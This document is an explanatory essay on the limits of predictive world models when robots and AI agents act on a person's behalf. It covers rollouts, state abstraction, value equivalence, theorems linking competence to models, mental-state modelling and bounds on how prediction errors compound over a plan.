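# Limits of predictive world models in delegated action and agent behaviour

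## What a predictive world model is and how it enters delegated action

A predictive world model is software that takes the current state of an environment, such as a kitchen, a road junction or a spreadsheet, and an action, then predicts the state that will follow. Engineers have long written such models by hand as equations. The ones that matter most in current AI are neural networks, which learn from recordings of what happened after past actions. Interest in world models has grown because people now hand whole tasks to robots and AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions over many steps) and want to know in advance what will happen.

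Suppose the owner of a service robot tells it to clear the dinner table. The robot's software plans 20 moves. Before the robot starts, a world model turns the plan into a short predicted video, which the owner watches on a phone. In the video, the plates are moved to the counter, nothing falls, and the table ends up empty. The owner would like to leave the room. Whether the video justifies leaving depends on what kind of thing it is, and explaining that requires some terms.

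### States, actions and rollouts

The *state* of the table, s, is the set of facts at one moment that, together with the robot's next action, determine what happens next. These facts are where each plate stands, how full the jug is, how wet the glasses are, and what the gripper holds. An *action*, a, is a single move, such as lifting the nearest glass. The *transition function* P(s' | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s' after the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose lifting a wet glass works 97 times in 100 and the glass slips the other 3. Then P is 0.97 for the state with the glass in the gripper and 0.03 for the state with the glass on the floor.

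Nobody fully knows that function for the real kitchen. A world model approximates it with P̂(s' | s, a). A forecast can fail because P̂ differs from P or because the model starts from a wrong estimate of s.

A model often predicts from the wrong starting state because an agent rarely has access to the whole state. The agent has only *observations*, such as camera images, sensor readings or the text on a screen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) builds its account on this gap, using a framework called the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions change a hidden state that observations only partly reveal. For example, a camera cannot see how full an opaque jug is, and deleting a file can change the state of a computer without producing any informative output (*From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, 2026). Many working models therefore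 predict the next observation from the history of observations and actions, P̂(o' | h, a), without representing the state explicitly. A video generator that works from camera images and planned moves is one example.

A *policy*, π(a | h), is the rule, often a trained network, by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. Policies and world models are easy to run together, because they fit together mathematically. With the task held fixed, Zhu writes the probability of an action and its observed result as a product:

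P(o', a | h) = π(a | h) · P(o' | h, a)

The left-hand factor is the policy, which describes what the agent will do, and the right-hand factor is the world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent does it. The two are distinct even when one network learns both, as some now do.

To forecast 20 moves, the model predicts the state after move 1, uses that prediction as the starting point for move 2, and so on to move 20. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*, and the number of steps is its *horizon*, here 20. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) usefully keeps the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what a model generates. Every step after the first starts from a prediction instead of the real table, so errors can accumulate.

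How much this matters depends on how the robot acts. If it carries out all 20 moves without looking again, it works in *open loop*. If it observes the table as it goes and adjusts, it works in *closed loop*. A common closed-loop method is model predictive control: plan several moves ahead with the model, carry out the first, observe, and plan again. Each fresh observation replaces a prediction with evidence about the real table. (Papers on evaluating world models also use "open loop" and "closed loop" for ways of testing the model itself. For someone overseeing a robot, the sense that matters is whether the robot looks.)

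### From Craik's small-scale model to learned models

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by running a model. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Craik compared this to mechanical models such as Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but whose movements combine as the components of a tide do. Designers tested a model of the liner Queen Mary in a tank because that was cheaper than building ships to see which ones worked. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can likewise try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Craik also warned that a working model is "bound somewhere to break down" because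 it differs from what it imitates.

Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into neural networks by giving a controller an extra module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. Most current work descends from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes a three-part system for a simple video game in which the player must dodge fireballs. One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the current numbers, the player's action and its own memory to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. A very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, chose the moves. The training data came from 10,000 games of random play.

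Ha and Schmidhuber then trained the controller entirely inside the predicted game, which they called a dream, and moved it to the real one. There it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the usual standard of 750 for solving the game.

This success depended on a setting that controls how much randomness the predictions contain. With very little randomness, the controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. The monsters in the predicted game did not shoot fireballs, whatever the controller did. Ha and Schmidhuber tried five settings, and the two with the highest scores in the predicted game had the two lowest in the real one. A flawless predicted run may therefore mean that the plan is good, or that the model has left out a danger.

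### What goes by the name in 2026

The term has since come to be used much more widely. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object now called world models. They distinguish a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts what would follow from a chosen action, from a broad sense that includes any model that generates future states of the world.

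An overseer needs a world model in the narrow sense, one that takes the action as an input. A network trained on thousands of videos of waiters learns what usually happens when waiters are at work. It may correctly predict that a table in such a video will end up clear, but the owner wants to know what would happen if this robot made these 20 moves. Zhu makes the same point more generally, arguing that a model without the action as an input averages over the behaviour in its training data.

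Among models that take the action into account, three families matter for delegated tasks. One is video simulators, which generate the camera images that would follow from a series of robot commands. They are very convenient because a person can watch the result.

In a latent world model, an encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, and the model predicts how that list will change instead of generating images. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM as examples and attributes the appeal of such models to efficiency. A robot can compare more candidate plans in the same time if it does not have to generate every frame of each. However, people cannot view the predicted numbers as a scene, so an owner who wants to inspect the forecast needs another step to turn it into pictures or words.

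Language models can also serve as world models for software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates a computer terminal by predicting what it would show next, given the current screen and some keystrokes. Other agents can then train in the simulation without using a real machine. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a model for office programs. Given a screenshot of Word, Excel or PowerPoint and a proposed action, it first writes a short description of what will change, then draws the next screenshot. However, Zhu notes that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long horizons.

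### Renderers, simulators and planners

One popular taxonomy sorts world models by their output. It comes from *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. A *renderer* produces observations, usually images for people to view. A *simulator* produces states, meaning geometry, positions and physical properties that another program can compute with. A *planner* takes an observation and a goal and produces actions.

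This division fits the vocabulary above well. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the simulator approximates the transition function, the renderer approximates the step from state to observation, and the planner chooses what to do. If a world model is defined as something that predicts the next state, the simulator is the central case, and a planner is closer to a policy that may contain a world model.

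The Shanghai authors also object that the scheme classifies outputs without specifying what the model inside is like. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, for instance, can generate video, predict the results of actions or propose actions, depending on how someone sets it up. The objection seems right, and it limits what a buyer can learn from the labels. The labels are still useful for spotting one mistake, in which a robot's owner looks at a renderer's output and draws a conclusion that only a good simulator would support. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, call this the visual plausibility trap. A generated building can look sound but have no stable structure, and a predicted glass can look firmly gripped in a video whose generator has no usable estimate of friction.

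### Delegated action and the overseer

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation in *Babysitting AI Agents* as giving a system the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. They stress that users also give the agent discretion over how to do the task, because instructions are short. For example, "Clear the table" does not specify whether to remove a half-full wine glass, the newspaper, or medicine that someone put out for the morning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the person who delegates transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, and retains authority over it.

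The *overseer* is the person or system that approves, watches or stops the agent. In the kitchen example, it is the owner. In a company, it may be a monitoring program or an employee who did not set the task.

An overseer who watches everything an agent does loses the benefit of delegating. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a post by a Reddit user who closely supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the problem as structural, because the more automated a process is, the less a supervisor can monitor it without giving up the autonomy that made automation attractive. Attention also drifts over time. Waiting for visible trouble is no safer, since in a study with 73 experienced users of AI agents, Mittal and colleagues found that the failures people rated as most severe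 were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

Forecasts are therefore appealing, since they let the overseer examine a plan before it can do any harm. Trying an action and reversing it if it goes wrong is a less reliable approach. Some physical actions, such as dropping a glass, can't be reversed at all, and reversal is limited even on a computer. Guan and colleagues point out that undo functions in office software are limited and that one wrong click can corrupt a document or derail a long piece of work.

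### Three places where the forecast enters

A world model can enter delegated action at three points, with a different person or program relying on it each time.

The agent may *plan* with the world model. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, an agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the screen each would produce, and the agent picks one to carry out. The clearing robot could likewise compare lifting the jug first with lifting the glasses first. The model's errors then directly affect the choice of action.

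A developer may *test* the agent inside the world model before release, running the policy through thousands of predicted dinner tables and counting the breakages. This costs less than physical testing and can cover rare or dangerous situations that nobody would stage for real, but the score is only as reliable as the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that understates how easily a car skids in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast, and will still score well if the developer tests it in the same model.

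The model may also serve as a *predictive guardrail*, a check that forecasts an action's consequences and can warn about the action or block it before the agent carries it out. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the situation where this looks most attractive, in which an agent calls outside tools and databases, each call changes something the agent cannot see directly, and a world model can predict the outcome before the agent commits to the call. The owner's video is a simple guardrail in which a human makes the final decision.

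Yu and colleagues argue against rating a world model with a single number for all these uses, since each use depends on different properties. Planning needs a model that responds correctly to small differences between actions and predicts outcomes accurately over long horizons. Testing needs a model that ranks policies in the same order as their real performance. Yu and colleagues don't list blocking an action as a separate use, but it seems to have a different requirement again. A guardrail has to be right about the rare harmful outcome, and an excellent average record on ordinary actions is little evidence that it will be.

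The owner's decision is one case of a general question, which is when a good prediction justifies letting an agent act unwatched. A good prediction has to meet a more definite standard than being convincing, and the agent might act unwatched for anything from a single move to the whole evening. The answer also depends on the stakes, since an owner might reasonably accept the model's video for a table of plastic plates but refuse the same video when there is a lit candle among the glasses.

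## Deciding what the model may leave out

A forecast for a table with a lit candle on it has to include the flame but can leave out the pattern on the tablecloth. Every world model leaves out a great many details, usually without anyone having decided to, and the overseer has to judge which omissions are harmless. That judgment should rest much more on which actions the agent can take and which outcomes the overseer cares about than on how detailed the forecast looks.

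### Why every model leaves something out

A world model has to leave things out, partly because sensors cannot detect everything. Better sensors would not remove the problem, because the modeller is smaller than the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to include Emmy, so her self-model would need to be as big as she is. A kitchen robot and an agent on a company's network are both in Emmy's position.

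This undermines some standard guarantees about learning. Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and shifts confidence towards those that fit the evidence. Many results about it assume *realizability*, which means that the true world is on the list. An agent that can't store even one fully accurate description of its world can't rely on that assumption. Demski and Garrabrant note that its predictions can still do almost as well as those of the best hypothesis on its list, but this helps little if no hypothesis includes the candle. The agent's probabilities may also be badly calibrated, its beliefs may oscillate forever, and it may get causes wrong.

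Computation is limited too. An agent could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions and still work out the consequences only very approximately, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as a case of *logical uncertainty*. A robot may have only a second or two to compare plans, so its software would have to simplify even if its designers had the true transition function.

A forecast can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and then deliberately prove it wrong. A milder case occurs in the kitchen when the owner watches a clean predicted run and so leaves the room. If every recording used to train the model had a person nearby, ready to steady a wobbling jug, then by prompting the owner to leave, the forecast has removed one of the conditions that made it accurate.

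The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton doubt that larger models will solve this. Their *big world hypothesis* (2024) is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their core argument as being that the world grows more complex as the computing power available to simulate it increases. Huh and colleagues take the opposing view in their *platonic representation hypothesis* (2024), which holds that larger models have fewer ways to solve the growing number of tasks required of them, and may converge on the function that generates reality. This disagreement probably matters less to the robot's owner than it seems to, because a model that had every law of spilling liquids right would still need tonight's water level in this jug as an input.

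Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give the hypothesis a formal basis. They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation and prove that such an agent remains constrained whatever its capacity. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and its eight neighbours. A model needs a 3 × 3 block of cells to predict one cell one step ahead, and a 5 × 5 block to predict it two steps ahead. The block grows by two cells per side with each step, so predicting 20 steps ahead takes 41 × 41, or 1,681 cells. A model can therefore safely leave out less as it predicts further ahead. For example, the robot can ignore a cat in the hallway when predicting the result of its first move, but may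 need to include it when predicting the twentieth, because the cat could be on the table by then.

How much an agent has to ignore depends on how its resources grow relative to the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that, for a decision-maker with limited memory, the loss from mistakes can shrink towards zero if memory grows faster than the complexity of the world. Otherwise, the decision-maker effectively ignores almost all possible states, whatever learning rule it uses. An agent that ignores most of the world can still act fairly well. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a result by Dong and colleagues (2022) that a small agent in a complex environment still learns, but falls short of the best unlimited agent by an amount that depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity.

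### When two situations can share a model state

An *abstraction* is a mapping φ that assigns each real state s a model state z = φ(s). Usually, many real states share the same z. If φ records only where a cup stands, a full cup and an empty cup in the same place have the same model state. The world model predicts the next model state z' from the current state z and the action a, using P̂(z' | z, a), so it makes the same prediction for both cups given the same action.

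There is a precise condition under which this costs nothing. Two real states s₁ and s₂ can share a model state if, for every action a and every model state z',

P(φ(s') = z' | s₁, a) = P(φ(s') = z' | s₂, a)

and the action brings the same immediate reward in both. Computer scientists call a grouping of states that meets this condition throughout a *bisimulation*. When it holds, the discarded detail would not improve any forecast of the model's own states, over one step or a thousand.

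The cups meet the condition when the robot reaches for one, because its hand ends up at the cup whether or not there is anything inside. The shared state is therefore harmless for reaching. Tipping a full cup wets the table, but tipping an empty one doesn't, so the condition fails for tipping.

Suppose the recordings used to train the model include 100 tipped cups, of which 10 were full. If the model leaves out whether a cup is full, the best it can do is give every cup a 0.1 probability of a spill. The true probability is 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one, so the forecast is wrong for every cup. A test on similar recordings would not reveal this, because about 10% of tips would cause spills, as predicted. More recordings of the same kind would only make the 0.1 estimate more precise. That estimate also depends on where and when the recordings were made. If they show a café at closing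 time and the robot works at breakfast, when more cups are full, even the average will be wrong.

The condition has to hold for every action the agent can take. A robot that can only reach for cups and push them may have an adequate model, but if an update teaches it to tip them, the same unchanged model becomes dangerous. The order of actions also matters. A forecast of "reach, then tip" needs the water level from the start, unless the robot looks into the cup when it gets there and makes a new forecast.

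Exact bisimulation is too strict for a real kitchen. A full cup is heavier, so the grip might slip slightly more often, and that difference alone would separate the two states. Practical models merge states that behave almost alike. This introduces a small one-step error, which may grow over a long plan.

### Which outcomes the model has to get right

Another way to relax the condition is to ask only that the model be right about what its user will compute with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact. Many planning methods work by repeating one calculation, the *Bellman update*:

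T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S') ]

Here A is the action that policy π chooses in state s, S' is the next state, r is the immediate reward, and v is any function that gives each state a score. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The update scores a state by the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected score of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and a given set of scoring functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

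Suppose the robot turns a cup upside down in the dish rack and succeeds 97 times in 100. Ignoring rewards and discounting, let the scoring function v be 1 if the cup ends up in the rack and 0 otherwise. The update gives 0.97 for both a full cup and an empty one, so a model that omits the water gives the correct value for both. A second scoring function is 1 only if the cup is in the rack and the counter is dry. Its correct values are 0.97 for the empty cup and 0 for the full one, but if half the cups in the training data were full, the model that omits the water returns 0.485 for both.

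Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as policies or functions are added. When all possible policies and functions are included, only a perfect model remains. They also show that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies, k independent functions and known rewards, the model can vary in at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. In a toy kitchen with 10 states and 3 actions, 3 policies and 5 functions leave at most 150 dimensions free. With 10 functions instead of 5, the bound reaches zero and the requirements fix the whole transition function, which leaves no room to simplify it.

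Training a model for general predictive accuracy doesn't avoid this choice. Grimm and colleagues also prove that when a model is too small to represent everything, the version that best fits the data overall may not be value equivalent, even though another version of the same size would be. They argue that their principle helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program. The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), restates that the approach is attractive because the model can ignore anything irrelevant to the task.

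Leaving out details is also a danger for an overseer, because somebody has to decide what "the task" includes. If the reward counts cups in the rack, a model that leaves out water can be excellent for planning but can't warn about a wet counter. Reusing a successful planning model as a guardrail would be a mistake without first checking which outcomes its training rewarded it for predicting. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the overseer's concerns are extra scoring functions. The candle, the newspaper and the medicine each need one, and the agent's developer may not have thought of any of them.

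### Whether good control requires a good model

If skill at a task guaranteed an accurate model, an overseer could skip deciding what the model may leave out, because a good track record would show that nothing important was missing.

The best-known version of this claim is the *good regulator theorem*, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model, and people usually quote the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But the mapping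 could assign the same action to every state. For example, a lid on a pan of soup keeps the stove clean whether or not the soup is boiling, but nobody could use the lid to predict when the soup will boil.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite position in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from continual sensing and acting without any internal representation. Richens and colleagues grant that agents trained without an explicit model have since done well across many tasks, though they cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway. Brooks's approach makes sense where sensing is easy and mistakes can be easily undone. It is less useful for approving an action in advance, because a robot that has to learn from the world whether the jug will fall must risk dropping it.

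Richens and colleagues then prove a stronger result of their own. In their setup an agent receives a goal that consists of sub-goals to complete in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer a choice between such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. By their Theorem 1, for any n above 1, such an agent's policy is enough to work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

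|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses a series of bets to recover probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a greasy glass slips 3 times in 10 when the robot lifts it. The experimenter sets a goal involving 50 lifts, which the robot can achieve in either of two ways, with at most r slips or with more than r. The robot's actions show which it is pursuing. A competent robot pursues the likelier one, so as r rises from 0, its choice switches at around the median number of slips. The median here is 15, and dividing it by 50 gives the slip probability of 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch further from the median, so the bound includes its failure rate.

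The bound is informative for common events. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51, (n − 1)(1 − δ) = 50 × 0.9 = 45. The permitted error for a transition of probability 0.5 is then √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the agent's policy must encode a probability between roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

For a transition of probability 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.021. That is smaller in absolute terms but about twice the probability, so an estimate of zero satisfies the bound and a competent agent may treat the event as impossible. If a glass slips once in 100 lifts, then 50 lifts will pass without a slip about 60% of the time. An agent with perfect information would therefore bet on "no slips", and so would an agent that treated slips as impossible. The agent would have to handle goals of depth 222 for the bound to rule out an estimate of zero at this failure rate. For an event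 of probability 0.001, the depth would have to be more than 2,200.

The theorem also depends on assumptions that don't hold in most kitchens. The environment must be finite, the agent must observe it fully, and its transition probabilities must not change over time. Full observation presupposes that someone has already chosen the state variables, so the theorem is no help in deciding whether to include the water level. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible events such as breaking a glass, and therefore most of the harm that an overseer would want to prevent.

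The result seems more robust than its worst-case form suggests. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. The low average suggests that the method captures ordinary dynamics well, but its relative errors on rare events could still be large.

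Theorem 2 covers *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Nobody can infer anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, because the agent only needs to pick the best action. A robot that always lifts glasses by the stem might do so because the stem works 99% of the time and the rim 98%, or because the figures are 50% and 10%. So passing a thousand single-step tests is no evidence, of this kind at least, that an agent has a model of what its actions do.

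A record of success on long and varied tasks is better evidence, because it suggests that the policy encodes the common dynamics of the environment where the agent earned the record. Richens and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the agent uses them to plan. They also conclude that an agent cannot be competent at long-horizon tasks in environments whose dynamics it cannot feasibly learn. If the big world hypothesis is right, those include many of the environments where people would like to use agents.

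### What people believe, intend and permit

Some omissions would remain even if the robot had perfect cameras. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A model that tracks only objects locates the mug correctly but mispredicts her behaviour, because she will look where she believes the mug is. The model leaves out her belief, just as a model could leave out the water in the earlier example of the full and empty cups. Fei and Zhao state the condition formally. If two mental states can accompany the same physical scene and lead to different actions, no model of the physical scene alone can predict both actions correctly.

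Fei and Zhao tested the idea on 448 short stories told in text, images or video. For each story, a system had to pick a character's most likely next action from six options. Eight language models that answered directly scored 63.3 out of 100 on average. When the same models first wrote out the physical and mental state and simulated the result of each option, they averaged 87.9. Removing the mental part from this procedure lowered the score by 12.1 points, and removing the physical part lowered it by 16.5. Fei and Zhao examined one OpenAI model more closely. The full procedure improved its score over direct answering by 26.4 points on stories about relations between people and by 14.0 on stories about objects and resources.

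This is good evidence that mental states carry information that the physical scene lacks, but weaker evidence that a household robot could estimate those states. People scored 98.5 on the same stories, so the right answers must have been fairly obvious to a human reader, whereas a real dinner guest's mental state is often not obvious. Fei and Zhao also supplied correct intermediate results to see where the procedure went wrong. The largest gain came from correcting its simulation of how the scene and the people in it would change, which is the part a forecast depends on most.

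Not every task needs a model of what people think. Fei and Zhao observe that a gripper can close around a cup without one, whereas an assistant deciding whether to hand someone the cup may need one. Their example of a robot that moves a misplaced medicine bottle without telling anyone closely resembles the dinner table example. The robot may predict the physical result perfectly, with the bottle upright and undamaged on a shelf, but the person who put it out for the morning doesn't know that it has moved.

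A longer record of a person can help a model infer their beliefs and habits. *Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that keeps an estimate of one person's state and revises it at each encounter. In its badminton example, an unstable movement might be typical of the player, reflect a more demanding exercise or signal a change in the player's condition, and earlier sessions help the model tell which. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related system that infers mental states from what people say and simulates how past experience shapes those states.

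Intent and consent are harder cases. Suppose a half-full glass of wine stands at an empty chair. The guest may have finished with it, or may be on the phone in the next room. The glass looks the same either way, so a sharper image would not help. A good model might estimate from past dinners that the guest would agree to its removal with probability 0.9, but a forecast of what the guest would say if the robot asked is not permission. The difference is trivial when pouring away wine, but before deleting a colleague's draft or giving someone medicine, the agent needs an actual answer from a person with the authority to give it. Fei and Zhao reach a similar view from their work on modelling. They think the strongest use of mental-state models in care is to recognise when not to act autonomously, so that a system unsure about consent asks or defers.

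### Questions to ask of an omission

Suppose a company's agent tidies a shared folder, and its world model leaves out which files colleagues have open. The overseer could ask whether the model may leave this out.

1. Which of the agent's available actions would turn out differently? Reading a file would not, but renaming or deleting one might. The list should include whatever the agent does when something goes wrong, such as restoring an old version, because those actions seldom appear in the plan that the overseer approves.
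2. Who would mind the difference? The agent's score may depend only on how orderly the folder is, in which case its training gave the model no reason to represent a colleague's lost edits.
3. How soon would the difference show? The conflict might appear only when the colleague saves the file 40 minutes later. A forecast of the next 10 clicks could be entirely accurate and still miss it.
4. How rare is it? If one file in 200 is open at the wrong moment, dozens of tidy folders are weak evidence that the agent takes open files into account.
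5. Where could the missing fact come from, and would it arrive in time? The file system can report that a file is open. Only the colleague can confirm that an old draft is no longer needed. If the colleague is on holiday, the sensible course is to leave the draft alone, and an overseer who can't count on the agent to do so should take away its permission to delete.

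## Calculating how fast errors grow along a plan

A model that merges states that behave almost alike is slightly wrong at every step. A one-millimetre error hardly matters in a single forecast, but such errors can accumulate over a 20-move rollout. The maximum total error depends on the size of each new error and on how strongly the environment magnifies small differences.

### The error after n moves

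Suppose the clearing robot's world model, given a glass's true position, predicts where the glass will be after one move with an error of at most 1 mm. This 1 mm limit is the *one-step error*, ε. The environment's *growth factor*, L, also called the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which one move can multiply an existing difference between two states. For example, if two copies of the table differ only in the position of one glass, by 10 mm, and the same push increases that difference to 12 mm, L is at least 1.2.

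Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, set out the standard derivation. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after k moves. The next move contributes to the error in two ways. The model gets the effect of the move slightly wrong, which costs at most ε. It also starts from the predicted state instead of the real one, and even a perfect model would turn that existing gap into one of up to L × e_k. Together these give

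e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + ε

If the model starts from the true state, the error is at most ε after one move, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After n moves,

e_n ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) = ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1)

When L = 1 every term in the sum is 1, and the bound is simply nε. With ε = 1 mm, the largest possible errors are:

| Growth factor | 5 moves | 10 moves | 20 moves | 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
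| L = 0.8 | 3 mm | 4 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| L = 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| L = 1.2 | 7 mm | 26 mm | 187 mm | 7.3 m |

When L is below 1, the environment corrects errors. A slotted dish rack does this, since its slots guide a plate to the same place even if the robot lowers it slightly off centre. The total error then never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 5 mm here, however long the plan is. Sliding a plate across a flat table leaves differences roughly unchanged, so L is about 1. Stacking bowls can push L above 1, because a small lean in the lower bowls becomes a larger one higher up.

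For L = 1.2, halving the one-step error would cut the 20-move figure from 187 mm to 93 mm. Halving the number of moves instead would reduce it to 26 mm. An overseer who can't get a better model may therefore gain even more by asking for a shorter plan.

Early errors also matter most when L is above 1, because every later move magnifies them. The first five moves account for about 115 of the 187 mm. Li and colleagues point out that standard training nevertheless gives every one-step prediction equal weight.

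An error e_0 in the estimated starting position adds a further term, L^n × e_0. If the robot's camera reading of the glass's position is initially off by 1 mm, that error alone can grow to 38 mm after 20 moves at L = 1.2.

### Where the bound is too high, and where it fails

The formula gives an upper limit, and real errors are usually smaller. It assumes that the model makes its largest possible error at every move, that every move magnifies existing differences as much as possible, and that all errors point the same way. If the 1 mm errors pointed in random directions and L were 1, the typical total after 20 moves would be about √20, or 4.5 mm, instead of 20 mm. Errors with a common cause don't cancel like this. For example, a camera mounted slightly askew would shift every prediction in the same direction, and 20 mm would be a fair estimate.

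If the bound is smaller than the error the task can tolerate, the owner has good reason to trust the forecast. If it is larger, the plan may still work, but the calculation can't assure that. The calculation also requires values of ε and L that hold for every state and action the plan might reach, and nobody can find these values just by inspecting a neural network.

Contact between objects causes a more serious problem. If the robot lets go of a glass whose centre of gravity is 0.5 mm inside the table's edge, the glass stays put, but if it is 0.5 mm outside, the glass falls 750 mm to the floor. One move has turned a difference of 1 mm into one of about 750 mm. If the two positions were only 0.01 mm apart, still on either side of the edge, the move would multiply the difference by about 75,000. No finite L covers every such pair, so the derivation fails. Gripping has a similar threshold,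 since a slightly weaker squeeze can make the robot drop the glass.

Li and colleagues write that L is usually above 1 in manipulation tasks with a lot of contact. That seems to understate the problem, since there may be no usable L at the moment of contact. The formula can still help if the plan stays far enough from the threshold. If the plan is for the robot to put the glass down 60 mm from the edge and the error bound at that point is 26 mm, the glass will not fall. At 20 mm from the edge, the bound can't rule out a fall, and any forecast of the later moves depends on whether the glass is still on the table.

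### When the model has the probabilities wrong

Millimetres are also a poor measure for software, where a click one pixel to the left may delete a file instead of saving it. For environments with separate outcomes and some randomness, researchers use the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the error in a policy's expected score instead of the error in its position. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, it is

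|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's expected total reward in the real environment, and V̂ is its expected total reward in the model. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. As before, γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that contribute significantly to the total. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state.

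Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each move until it drops a glass, and nothing afterwards. The true chance of a slip is 3 in 100, but the model's estimate is 1 in 100. The model's probability is therefore 0.02 too high for "held" and 0.02 too low for "slipped", so ε_T is 0.04. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 moves and the highest possible score is 20. If the model's rewards are correct, the lemma limits the error in the predicted score to 7.6 points.

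The second term contains the square of the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the loss from errors in the transition model can therefore grow quadratically with the horizon, while errors in the reward do less harm. A longer plan gives the model more chances to predict the wrong state, and each wrong state then affects more later steps.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the damage. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. In the glass example, each step preserves at least 98% of the previous overlap, so at least 0.98^20, or 67%, remains after 20 moves. This leads to a tighter bound:

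|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the robot, this lowers the error bound from 7.6 points to 5.5. The difference between the two bounds is larger over longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, the original lemma's bound is 198, which is uninformative because the highest possible score is 100. The new bound is 66.

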